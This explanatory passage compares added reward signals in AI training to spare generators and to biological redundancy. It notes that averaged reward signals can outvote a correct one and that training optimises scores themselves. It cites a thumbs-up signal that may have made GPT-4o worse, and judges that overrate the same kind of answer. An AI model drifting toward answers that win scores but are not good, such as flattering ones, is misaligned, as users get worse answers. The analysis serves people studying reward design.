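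An added reward signal differs from a spare generator in when it takes effect. A spare generator does nothing until the main one stops, so a poor one is usually just a waste of money. A reward signal that a developer adds to the total affects training from the first step, so a poor one can make the system worse even while every other signal is working well. The thumbs-up signal may have made GPT-4o worse in this way.

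In a body, one working part is often enough. If one potassium current weakens as a crab's nerve cell warms, another can still end the burst. But if training follows the average of several reward signals, one good signal can correctly give a bad answer a low score and still be outweighed by the others, unless the developer has given it a veto or set its low scores to stop the training run.

Natural selection also checks the body's signals against survival and reproduction, an outside check that reward signals lack. An animal whose fullness signals all came on too early would tend to starve, so the fault would tend to die out. Training selects for the scores themselves, so if every judge overrates the same kind of answer, that kind of answer becomes more common until somebody compares it with a known solution, a later outcome or other evidence from outside the panel.
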